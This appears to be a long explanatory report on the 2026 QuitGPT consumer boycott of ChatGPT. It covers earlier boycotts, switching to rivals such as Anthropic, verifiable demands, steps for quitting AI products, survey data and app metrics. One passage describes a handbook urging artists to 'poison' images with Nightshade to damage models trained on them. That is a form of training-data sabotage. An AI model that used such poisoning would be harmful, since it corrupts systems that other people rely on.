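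The Nestlé boycott took much longer to get results. In 1977 American campaigners asked shoppers to avoid Nestlé's products because of how the company sold infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had only dirty water to mix it with. They wanted Nestlé to stop advertising formula to the public, giving mothers free samples, and sending out sales staff dressed as nurses. The World Health Organization adopted an international marketing code in 1981, Nestlé agreed to follow it, and the campaigners ended the boycott in 1984. Four years later they started another, accusing Nestlé of still giving hospitals free formula. Lost sales alone don't explain the agreement, because the campaign had also led to a US Senate hearing and years of bad publicity.

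### Were successful boycotts "narrow and easy"?

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who supports QuitGPT, argues in the Irish Examiner article *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that the most effective consumer boycotts were "narrow and easy". They had one clear target and asked people to do something simple. His examples are the Montgomery bus boycott and the boycotts of Nestlé and Bud Light. He thinks campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because they asked too much, whereas a ChatGPT user can cancel in ten seconds and find an equally good alternative.

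Bud Light fits this description very well. Nestlé fits it fairly well, since the campaign concerned one company and one kind of marketing, and a shopper could buy another brand of coffee. But Nestlé made so many products that a conscientious shopper had to read a lot of labels, and people had to keep up the boycott for years.

The Montgomery bus boycott had a narrow target, but taking part was hard. Black residents stayed off the city's buses for 381 days, and many of them walked to work. They managed it because they were well organised. They ran car pools, and Black taxi drivers lowered their fares. The boycott ended after the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated buses were unconstitutional, so the bus company's losses don't fully explain its success. People will evidently put up with a lot of inconvenience when they have a strong enough grievance and others around them are doing the same.

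The bigger problem is that Bregman picked boycotts that succeeded. Goya and Spotify were single companies that customers could leave without much trouble, yet neither boycott reduced sales. The University of Waikato's *Consumer resistance is rising in the age of Trump* points out that broad campaigns have sometimes worked too. Many countries and organisations refused for years to do business with South Africa under apartheid, though that boycott was broad and difficult.

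King's research gives Bregman some support, because the boycotts that got the most coverage usually had one prominent target. It offers much less evidence about how ease of joining affects a boycott, and King did not compare these campaigns with boycotts of whole industries. A narrow target probably helps a campaign get attention and win a concession. People are more likely to join a boycott if it is easy, but they can also easily abandon it when news coverage fades.

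### Where the customers go

When customers boycott one company, competitors usually gain. The United Church of Christ's *Boycott Basics*, a guide for church members, explains that people who stop eating at Taco Bell will mostly eat at Burger King or KFC instead. This shift of money, users or workers to a rival is called substitution. In the first month of the Bud Light boycott, shares in the rival brewer Molson Coors rose by 17%, according to the Marketing Accountability Standards Board. Some of the money may have stayed with Bud Light's American brewer, Anheuser-Busch, which also makes Michelob Ultra. Similarly, a ChatGPT subscriber who switches to another product built on OpenAI's models may still be sending money to OpenAI.

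Switching to a competitor doesn't weaken a boycott over one company's behaviour. People who leave OpenAI because of its president's political donations punish it whether they switch to a competitor or give up chatbots. But switching matters a great deal to someone who fears that AI companies will build something nobody can control, because the competitor may be trying to build the same thing.

Ten million cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions would cost OpenAI $2.4 billion a year. But if seven million of those subscribers paid the same price to another frontier company, the frontier companies together would lose only $720 million. The effect on AI development could be smaller still, or the boycott could even speed it up. If OpenAI spent 10 cents less on new models for every dollar it lost, and the rival spent 30 cents more for every dollar it gained, total spending on new models would rise by $264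 million.

Those rates are invented, but a rival may well respond more strongly than OpenAI. Anthropic's spending has followed its revenue more closely than OpenAI's has. Anthropic also now has more revenue than OpenAI, so a subscriber who switches from ChatGPT to Claude is no longer helping a smaller competitor.

Switching could also change how hard the companies race. A company losing customers may release its next model sooner to win them back, leaving less time for testing. Or it may struggle to raise money and fall behind, which would put less pressure on the leader. Nobody has good evidence on which is more likely.

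The best argument for switching is that it can reward better conduct. If a company lost customers whenever it weakened a safety commitment and gained them whenever it turned down a dangerous contract, caution would become profitable, even if the total amount of money in the industry stayed the same. But the companies would need to know why customers had moved, and the new company would need to behave better on the issue those customers cared about.

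A boycott is easiest when a close substitute exists, but the closest substitutes for ChatGPT come from other frontier companies. Boycotters who are worried about AI risk and want to slow the whole industry have to ask people to use something less capable, or nothing at all, and fewer people will agree to that.

### Is Anthropic a better choice?

Bregman regards Anthropic as significantly better than OpenAI, mainly because of a dispute in February 2026. By his account, the Trump administration demanded unrestricted Pentagon use of AI companies' technology, including mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for Chinese firms such as Huawei. That night, OpenAI signed a deal to take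 Anthropic's place.

The refusal is better evidence of principle than anything on a company's website, because Anthropic risked a lot of business by refusing. It matters most to people who object to surveillance and autonomous weapons. It does not show that Anthropic opposes military work in general, since the company was already supplying the Pentagon. It also has little bearing on how fast Anthropic develops more powerful AI.

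Anthropic's critics focus on that speed. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that develops its own more capable successors) after warning that such systems could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

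More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Marcus and several Nobel laureates were among them. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. Verdon is a founder of a movement that wants AI to advance faster, so the signatories can't all want Anthropic to slow down. Some of them run AI companies of their own. The statement's introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as racing towards superintelligence, and it doesn't suggest that OpenAI is safer. A reader could agree with all of it and still think Claude was the least bad of the leading chatbots.

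Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on November 30 that the company had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that critics doubted the motive because developers had accused Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects. Even six weeks is a real setback for a company in a race, and Amodei said the delay might be extended in January.

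In a message quoted by Fortune (2026), a researcher who had worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in 2026 wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". The researcher said OpenAI's staff had not properly taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic's staff justify racing by arguing that no rival would be as responsible, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Moving to Claude makes the world safer if that argument is right, but if it is wrong, the new subscriber is helping to fund one of the companies moving fastest towards very powerful AI.

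Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its products can do now, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud and to try to write malicious software.

The case for switching to Anthropic is strongest for people who are angry about OpenAI's politics or its work for the Pentagon. It is much weaker for people who want all frontier development to slow down, because Anthropic is one of the leading frontier developers.

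### Demands that outsiders can check

A company is more likely to concede if it knows exactly what would end the boycott. A useful demand specifies which person or company must act, what they must do and by when, how everyone will know it has been done, and who will then call off the boycott. Otherwise the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether the company has done enough. King suggests that companies facing so many boycotts might do better to wait until the news moves on.

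In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. He told Toyota to withdraw it, a very clear demand, and anyone could see whether the advertisement was still running. King recounts that Toyota soon pulled it and also promised to increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%.

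The Marketing Accountability Standards Board argues in *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* that the customer revolt against Bud Light was not really a boycott, because customers had changed their preferences for good and had set no terms for coming back. Their departure badly damaged the brand and may have frightened other companies. But Bud Light had little reason to make concessions, since nobody could promise that its customers would return.

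A promise about future behaviour is harder to check than the removal of one advertisement. In 1982 Nestlé set up a commission under Edmund Muskie, the former US Secretary of State, to investigate complaints about its formula marketing. Campaigners could also compare the company's conduct with the World Health Organization's published code. They still accused Nestlé of breaking its word, but when they resumed the boycott they could cite the code as a standard.

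A demand to stop political donations is fairly easy to put in this form. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc, a super PAC that supports Trump. Boycotters could ask OpenAI to announce by a certain date that neither the company nor its senior executives would give to any super PAC before the 2028 election. They would end the boycott once OpenAI made the announcement, and resume it if a donation appeared in the reports that super PACs must file with the Federal Election Commission.

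Even this demand has gaps. Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI may say it can't control what its executives do with their own wealth. Donors can also give to political non-profits that don't have to name them, so the demand would have to cover those as well and rely partly on trust. But a company can agree to the demand without changing its products or falling behind a competitor. There is also some precedent for success, as US companies have tended to make smaller campaign contributions after a boycott, and politicians have returned a larger share of them.

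A demand to stop building superintelligence is far more important if the people who fear it are right, but it is much harder to check. Researchers disagree on exactly what would count as superintelligence and which experiments lead towards it. A company could stop releasing models but keep training them in private. Outsiders would struggle to confirm even Anthropic's six-week delay without knowing when the training was originally due to begin. A company would also have a strong reason to refuse the demand, because its rivals might carry on.

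Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026 combined both kinds of demand. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. The percentage is easy to check against a public company's accounts, but Anthropic could hardly agree to it. On its third-quarter figures, it would have had about $3.4 billion left to cover $17.5 billion of operating expenses. Stopping AI development would eliminate many of those expenses, but it would also eventually eliminate most of the revenue.

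Boycotters could instead demand verifiable steps towards a halt. They might ask a company to let independent inspectors see its records of computing use, to notify the inspectors before each large training run, and to wait a fixed number of days before starting. They could also ask it to promise publicly to stop if named competitors also stop, and to support a law that would bind them all. An inspector could confirm most of this without defining superintelligence. Boycotters would also need to turn Marcus's condition, that the companies get their house in order, into verifiable steps before they could use it to decide when to end a boycott.

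A campaign that makes several demands has to decide whether meeting one of them is enough. If OpenAI stopped making political donations, the people who had left over its politics might well go back to ChatGPT. Those who feared superintelligence would then have to continue with far fewer supporters, while the company kept building the same models.

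## Giving up AI products

Rutger Bregman says a ChatGPT user can cancel in ten seconds, which is about right for someone who subscribed on OpenAI's website. Leaving completely takes longer, because Apple or Google may be collecting the payment, a copy of old conversations can take a week to arrive, and the user's phone, search engine and word processor probably contain AI as well.

### The steps for leaving

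Listing every AI product a person uses is a helpful first step, because the free ones are easy to forget. Receipts show which company bills for each subscription. A subscription bought on OpenAI's website won't appear among a phone's Apple or Google subscriptions, and some people have two subscriptions under different email addresses.

AI plans also come bundled with other products. Google AI Pro includes five terabytes of storage, and Google warns that customers who cancel lose the extra space for their email, files and photos, so they may have to move some of these first. Pixel 9 Pro buyers got a free year of Google's paid AI plan, and MobileSyrup's *Pixel 9 Pro's free year of Gemini Pro is running out* reminded them to cancel before Google started charging. A Techlicious writer who took a $20 Google plan tried to go back to a $1.99 one a couple of days later, but Google's storage page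 only suggested a more expensive upgrade.

The next step is to save any conversations worth keeping. ChatGPT users can request a copy in the app's settings, under "Data controls". The copy can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The download link works for only 24 hours, and the user has to be signed in to the account that requested it. Anyone who deletes the account while waiting could lose their conversations.

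Users then cancel the subscription with whichever company bills them. OpenAI's *Canceling your ChatGPT subscription* advises doing this at least 24 hours before the next billing date. The paid features keep working until the end of the period, and OpenAI doesn't automatically refund earlier charges. Uninstalling the app doesn't cancel the subscription, so someone who only deletes the app keeps paying, and OpenAI makes more profit from them because it no longer has the expense of answering their questions.

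A customer can stop paying for ChatGPT without deleting the account. Deletion is permanent, and OpenAI removes the person's data within 30 days, except for some that the law requires or allows it to keep, according to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*. OpenAI may also keep chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Deleting the account cancels a subscription billed by OpenAI, but one billed through Apple continues until the customer cancels it there. If the customer advertises on ChatGPT, the advertisements may keep running, and costing money, after the account is deleted.

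Anthropic's *Delete your Claude account* tells paying customers to cancel their subscription and wait for the paid period to end before deleting the account. Gemini keeps its history in the user's Google account, which most people need for other things. They can delete the Gemini history on its own and turn off Keep Activity, which is on by default for adults. Even with it off, Google stores new conversations for up to 72 hours.

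Switching off built-in AI features is the most tedious part. An iPhone has one switch for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and turning it off also removes the AI models stored on the phone, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026). Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has a separate checkbox in each program on each device. A person who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on two computers has to clear six boxes, and the phone and web versions have no such box. Removing the Copilot icon from the toolbar doesn't turn Copilot off. A broader privacy setting does, but it also turns off useful features such as automatic picture descriptions for blind readers.

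Users can't turn off Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. After each search, they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches* explains how to make Chrome apply the filter every time by adding a custom search address in the browser's settings. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) also found only workarounds.

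The last step is to tell the company why. A cancellation form may ask for a reason, but its preset answers probably won't include objections to working with the Pentagon or fears that AI could end the world. A short message to customer support can give the reason and say what would bring the customer back. The feedback buttons on AI Overviews are a poor place to protest, because Google uses that feedback to improve AI Overviews, according to its *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

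### How strict to be

Some people cancel one subscription but keep using the free version. Others give up one company's chatbot, all chatbots, or every AI feature they can find. Sean Boots, who works on making government data easier to use, describes a fairly strict form of this in *Generative AI vegetarianism* (Boots, 2026).

Boots turns off every optional AI feature, including Copilot, which he has had to turn off "over and over again". He ignores the ones he can't turn off, such as those in WhatsApp. He also avoids reading, watching or sharing anything made with generative AI. He prefers software without AI features and creators who don't use AI.

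He still uses a lot of older AI. He listens to playlists that an algorithm recommends, lets Google Photos sort his family pictures by face, and appreciates spellcheck and spam filters. He would even use an AI tool that reliably turned government PDFs into usable text. Such a tool might well run on the kind of model he avoids, so the line he draws between generative AI and other software is less clear than it looks.

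Boots gives nine reasons for avoiding generative AI, from bias and the loss of skills to the electricity that data centres use, and tells readers that one or two are enough. He calls himself a generative AI vegetarian because he doesn't object to other people using it, and his own job involves helping them do so. He jokes that a "generative AI vegan" would be less tolerant. He finds it easier to refuse the whole category than to decide case by case which uses are acceptable.

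His rules restrict what he uses but not which companies he deals with. He still uses Meta's WhatsApp and stores his photos with Google. This approach suits someone who wants to write and think unaided, but it is less useful to someone who wants to take money away from AI companies.

Sardina's *Boycott AI* starts with a list of companies to boycott. It includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Coca-Cola, Disney and Burger King because of how they use AI. He leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because, he says, anyone boycotting AI will already be avoiding them. He doesn't ask people to give up Windows, since replacing it takes technical knowledge, and he argues that a hundred imperfect boycotters are better than one perfect one. He is right about the money, because if each of the hundred cut their spending by a tenth, the companies would lose ten times as much as they would from one person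 who stopped completely. But this would not much comfort someone who feels that every payment makes them complicit.

Avoiding AI-made content is probably the hardest rule to keep, because nobody can reliably tell whether a person wrote a given article. A suspicious reader will sometimes shun a human writer by mistake. But avoiding this content reduces demand for what other people make with ChatGPT, which cancelling one's own subscription does not.

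The campaigning handbook *Resist AI* goes beyond abstention. It suggests that people opt out of letting social media companies train AI on their posts. It also tells artists how to "poison" their pictures with Nightshade, a tool that makes invisible changes meant to damage any model trained on the pictures. This is sabotage, as the handbook itself calls it, and someone could support a boycott but still think this wrong.

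### How many people avoid AI

Most American adults who don't use chatbots are not boycotting them. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 51% never used one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). The figure was 34% among people under 30 and 77% among those 65 or over. Two-thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

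Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said a lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited worry about what would happen to their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was cited by 29%, and concern about what other people might think by 3%. Pew did not ask about extinction, artists' rights, the environment or the companies' politics, so the survey doesn't measure how many people abstain for those reasons. Privacy is the closest of the five to a complaint about the companies. About 28% of all adults don't use chatbots and call privacy a major reason.

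A South Korean government survey of 50,750 people found that 55.5% did not use generative AI (Lee, 2026, *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*). Nearly half of the non-users saw no need for it or had no interest. About a quarter of the non-users in their sixties said they didn't know how to use it. Lee warns against grouping these people with those who have decided against using it.

*AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S.* (Richter, 2026) reports a Statista survey that came closer to measuring refusal. A quarter of its American respondents said they avoided AI wherever they could, and 18% said they used it but felt bad about it. People in the second group use AI and so could stop, and they might be easier to recruit for a boycott of ChatGPT.

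Surveys disagree on how many people use AI. In May 2026, Elon University found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% ever used a chatbot. Use was rising, but not fast enough to explain the gap, so the two surveys probably reached different people or asked the question differently. This is a reason for caution in citing the Pew figure as evidence that half the country is refusing AI.

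### Does leaving a free account hurt the company?

Most ChatGPT users have no subscription to cancel. If they leave, OpenAI no longer has to pay for the computing to answer them, so leaving could help the company.

Advertising brings in about a dollar a year per user. A free user who asks ten questions a week asks 520 a year, so advertising covers the cost only if an average answer costs less than a fifth of a cent. OpenAI doesn't publish its cost per answer. Someone who asks for long reports or pictures probably costs far more than a dollar a year, but someone who looks up an occasional recipe may not.

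Free users also sometimes become paying ones. If one in a hundred took out a $20-a-month subscription each year and kept it for 12 months, the average free user would bring in another $2.40 a year. That rate is a guess, but it shows future subscriptions could easily be worth more to OpenAI than today's advertising. The user count also helps the company raise money, though nobody can say how much one more user adds.

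Conversations may be useful as training data too. OpenAI may use what people type into personal accounts to improve its models, depending on their settings, but it excludes business accounts by default, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. One person's chats are a tiny fraction of what a billion people supply, and a free user can withhold them by changing the setting, without giving up the product. Google also uses people's searches to develop AI. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, describes a new setting that stops the company from training on media saved in a person's search history.

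Published figures are not good enough to show whether the average free user helps or harms OpenAI. A light user who sees advertisements, shares data and might subscribe probably benefits the company, while a heavy user who has turned off training and will never pay probably costs it money, at least for now.

Critics who use free ChatGPT heavily to cost OpenAI money would do the company little financial harm. If a million people did this and each cost OpenAI $10 a year, the total would be about what the company spends in an hour. They would also use more electricity and help OpenAI tell investors how popular ChatGPT is. Giving up ChatGPT is at least easier to explain to other people.

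Deleting an unused free account doesn't change ChatGPT's weekly user count, because the count only includes people who used it that week. The reasons to delete the account are to remove old conversations and to make it harder to go back.

### When AI can't be switched off

Schools that want Google Search have to accept the AI built into it. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts, New York and Los Angeles, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. Google said that it could not take AI out of Search. In early November it announced that it would switch off both Gemini and Search for school pupils' accounts unless their schools turned them on.

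More than 540 Google employees and contractors then signed a union petition asking the company to let schools have Search without AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*. They argued that cutting off Search would not persuade schools to accept AI and might lead them to drop Google's products altogether. This is plausible, but schools would find it difficult to leave Google, since 58% of the laptops and tablets shipped to American schools in 2025 ran on its Chrome operating system.

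The Los Angeles school district blocked Google's AI Overviews on its devices, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. Members of a parents' group spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday, November 13, and the Overviews were gone by Monday. The district, which has half a million students, probably used another company's software to block them, and it called the change temporary. An academic writing in CNA's *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026) also says that disabling the AI answers is technically possible, so Google could evidently offer a version without them. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, criticises Google for refusing.

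A single pupil could not have done what the district did, because pupils have to use the software their school chooses. Parents who object to AI may therefore achieve more by going to a school board meeting than by changing the settings at home.

Employees have a similar problem. At Purdue University, employees who want Copilot fully removed from a work account must ask the support desk, and an administrator then changes the account's permissions, according to the university's *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps*. Some employers go further and require staff to use AI. A worker who refuses risks discipline, and the AI company loses no money straight away if the employer has already paid for the licence. But if many staff leave the tool unused, the employer may buy fewer licences next time.

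*Resist AI* advises workers to tell their managers that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fail at jobs with several steps. That argument is out of date, because agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Concerns about confidential data or mistakes in a particular job will probably be more convincing.

### Alternatives and lapses

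Doing without AI altogether is the only alternative that supports no AI product. But people who do this may still give money to AI companies in other ways, such as by paying for Microsoft 365 with Copilot turned off.

Companies including Google, Meta and Alibaba also publish models that people can download and run on their own computers. The developer gets no subscription fee, and the user's questions can stay on the computer. This addresses most concerns about privacy and much of the concern about funding the developer. The developer still benefits if its model becomes popular and programmers build tools around it. Running the model locally also doesn't resolve an illustrator's objection to how the company trained it.

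People can also switch to products with less AI. Sardina recommends LibreOffice in place of Microsoft Office, Proton for email and file storage, and search engines such as DuckDuckGo and Startpage. LibreOffice is free, and a non-profit foundation supports it. However, Proton launched its own chatbot in 2025, and DuckDuckGo offers AI answers, though users can turn them off. DuckDuckGo has long relied on Microsoft for many of its results, and Startpage on Google, so some of their advertising revenue may still go to companies that build AI.

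The easiest replacement for a chatbot is another chatbot, so someone who cancels ChatGPT to give up AI may soon be paying the same $20 a month for Claude.

People who quit can also easily start using AI products again. ChatGPT works without an account, one conversation at a time, and a person who has deleted an account can open a new one with the same email address after 30 days. Someone who has decided in advance which exceptions to allow, such as a tool their employer requires, can make an exception without giving up the boycott.

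## What the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT achieved

QuitGPT began in early 2026 as a protest against OpenAI's politics. Public records showed that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc, the super PAC that supports Trump, and a few activists began telling their friends. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely, the organisers recall that their friends thought the donations were terrible and said they would switch to another chatbot. The campaign's first Instagram post got 20 million views, and social media drove most of the early growth.

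The organisers' second complaint was that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was screening résumés with a tool that ran on OpenAI's technology, as TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported. Neither complaint was about the safety of AI itself.

In February the actor Mark Ruffalo shared the campaign with his followers, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Rutger Bregman promoted it in newspapers. In the Irish Examiner, he asked free users to delete the app too, because their conversations still help OpenAI, and asked everyone who quit to tell at least one other person.

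The campaign grew much faster after Friday, February 27, when OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon dropping Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety", while QuitGPT said the deal allowed "any lawful purpose", including mass surveillance and killer robots, as Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. A Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, and QuitGPT rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

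Student groups at several universities then took up the campaign, and some Minnesota high school students began setting up QuitGPT clubs. When news broke in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, QuitGPT compared the company to a "greedy" algorithm, which takes the best immediate gain and ignores what follows.

### The demands and the amended Pentagon contract

QuitGPT wants OpenAI's executives to stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, presumably including Leading the Future, which Brockman has also funded. It also wants OpenAI to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill targets without human oversight. Its demands do not mention ICE's résumé tool. The organisers say they will stop only when OpenAI has met the demands and somebody has verified it.

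The organisers also say they want OpenAI to stop enabling authoritarianism, a broader goal that is much harder to verify than a donation.

As far as the public knows, OpenAI's executives have not promised to stop donating. In June, QuitGPT was still telling people to delete ChatGPT, so it evidently did not think OpenAI had met its demands.

OpenAI partly met the demand on surveillance. Within days of announcing the Pentagon deal, it amended the contract to say that the government would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute, and outsiders can't check what happens on a classified military network. The Pentagon had agreed to limits on autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's before the boycott surged, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, but QuitGPT did not trust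 those limits.

The boycott probably deserves some credit for the amendment. People were uninstalling ChatGPT and leaving angry reviews while OpenAI was deciding what to do, and King's research on earlier boycotts suggests that companies often concede because of bad publicity, before they lose many sales. But OpenAI's employees wanted similar limits, and some had signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. The organisers say Altman admitted at an all-staff meeting that he had handled the deal badly. He was talking to employees, so he may have been at least as worried about losing them as about customers leaving.

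OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making the change. It kept the contract and could present the new wording as clarifying limits it already accepted. Persuading Brockman to stop spending his own money on politics would be a clearer victory for QuitGPT, because no one at OpenAI had offered to do that.

### How many people took part

QuitGPT claimed 700,000 participants in February, 2.5 million in early March and four million by June, but these figures are not counts of lost customers. In February, TechRadar reported only about 17,000 pledges on the campaign's website, and Tom's Guide wrote that tens of thousands of people had signed up to cancel their subscriptions.

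The larger figures include people who did much less. Futurism reported that supporters could take part by quitting ChatGPT, cancelling a paid subscription or spreading the word. The 2.5 million counted anyone who had cancelled, promised to give up ChatGPT or posted online about boycotting it, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

By June the website was basing its total on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed the pledge, shared two posts and deleted the app could be counted four times. The total could also include people who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT, and might miss people who cancelled without telling anyone.

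The number of people who joined QuitGPT is easily confused with the number who cancelled because of it. Psst.org's introduction to its interview with the organisers says that the campaign mobilised over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. In the interview, the organisers said 4.5 million people had joined but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 people who joined. Psst.org had not verified either number.

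If the estimate is right, QuitGPT led about one in 250 of the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI had in February to cancel. At $20 a month each, the company would lose $48 million a year. The organisers also say that the cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market value, which is $7,500 for each lost subscriber, or about 31 years of fees. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so there was no public share price to confirm this. The organisers presumably multiplied the lost revenue by the high ratio of value to revenue that investors accepted at the time. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February, before adding their new money, and at $1.25 trillion in November.

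### What happened to the app

The best public evidence on the weekend of the Pentagon deal comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates mobile app use. Its analyst Kara Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% between Friday, February 27 and Saturday, February 28. QuitGPT's organisers give a figure of almost 600%.

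Sensor Tower's four-day average is more reliable than a one-day jump, which can mislead if the day before was unusually quiet. From February 28 to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged 200% more than in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number. Over the four days, that added eight days' worth of ordinary uninstalls.

News stories often compare the 295% with a normal uninstall rate of 9%. The 9% is the average percentage change in uninstalls from one day to the next, not the share of users who ordinarily deleted ChatGPT. Daily changes can average 9% without uninstalls growing by 9% a day, which would multiply them by 13 in a month. If uninstalls go from 100 to 150 and back to 100, they rise by 50% and then fall by 33%, so the average change is about 8% even though the number ends where it started.

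Nobody can convert these percentages into a number of lost users or cancelled subscriptions without knowing how many people delete ChatGPT on a normal day. Some people who deleted the app may also have reinstalled it a few days later.

Daily user figures are more helpful. US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but many people use ChatGPT for work or school, so some weekend decline is normal. Compared with the week before, daily users were down by only 2%. That is still many people for an app of ChatGPT's size, but it is a small change compared with the fourfold rise in uninstalls. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

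US visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on Sunday, March 1, than on Monday, February 23, though part of that difference is probably due to the weekend. US visits to Claude's website rose 6% between the same two days.

US downloads of ChatGPT rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, leaving Sunday's downloads about 6% below Thursday's. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday and passed 5,000 a day by Monday. These reviews may have embarrassed OpenAI, but 5,000 people are a very small share of the app's hundreds of millions of users.

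Claude gained much more than ChatGPT lost, in percentage terms. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by more than half over that Friday and Saturday.

QuitGPT was only partly responsible for this. Claude had already climbed about a hundred places in the App Store before the Pentagon dispute came to a head, from 124th on January 28 to the twenties by February 22. The last 20 or so places are harder to climb, because the most popular apps get far more downloads. But much of Friday's increase came before OpenAI had announced its deal. The people behind that early increase were probably responding to Anthropic's refusal, so they were part of a buycott of Anthropic more than a boycott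 of OpenAI. Sensor Tower also mentions that Anthropic had just introduced a way to import a user's saved information from another chatbot into Claude.

ChatGPT's mobile audience also started out 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude's audience grew by 10% and every new user had abandoned ChatGPT, ChatGPT would lose about one user in 600.

### ChatGPT's growth before and after

ChatGPT was losing market share long before QuitGPT existed. Its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to technology writer Alberto Romero's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Over the same year, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. The boycott did not cause ChatGPT's decline, but QuitGPT supporters have cited it as a sign that OpenAI is vulnerable,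 and they may be right.

A company can lose market share while gaining users. A chatbot whose share drops from 69.1% to 45.3% still gains users if the whole market grows by more than about 53%. ChatGPT seems to have been in this position. About 35 million people were paying for it in July 2025, according to a report described in ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 900 million weekly users, and said January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. These were the first two months of the boycott, though OpenAI published the figures just before the Pentagon deal increased QuitGPT's numbers.

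Growth in users then slowed for a while. OpenAI announced on July 31 that it had more than a billion active users, five months after reporting 900 million. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that the company had expected to reach a billion earlier in the year but faced more competition. The July figure covered all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex, so ChatGPT alone may have had fewer users.

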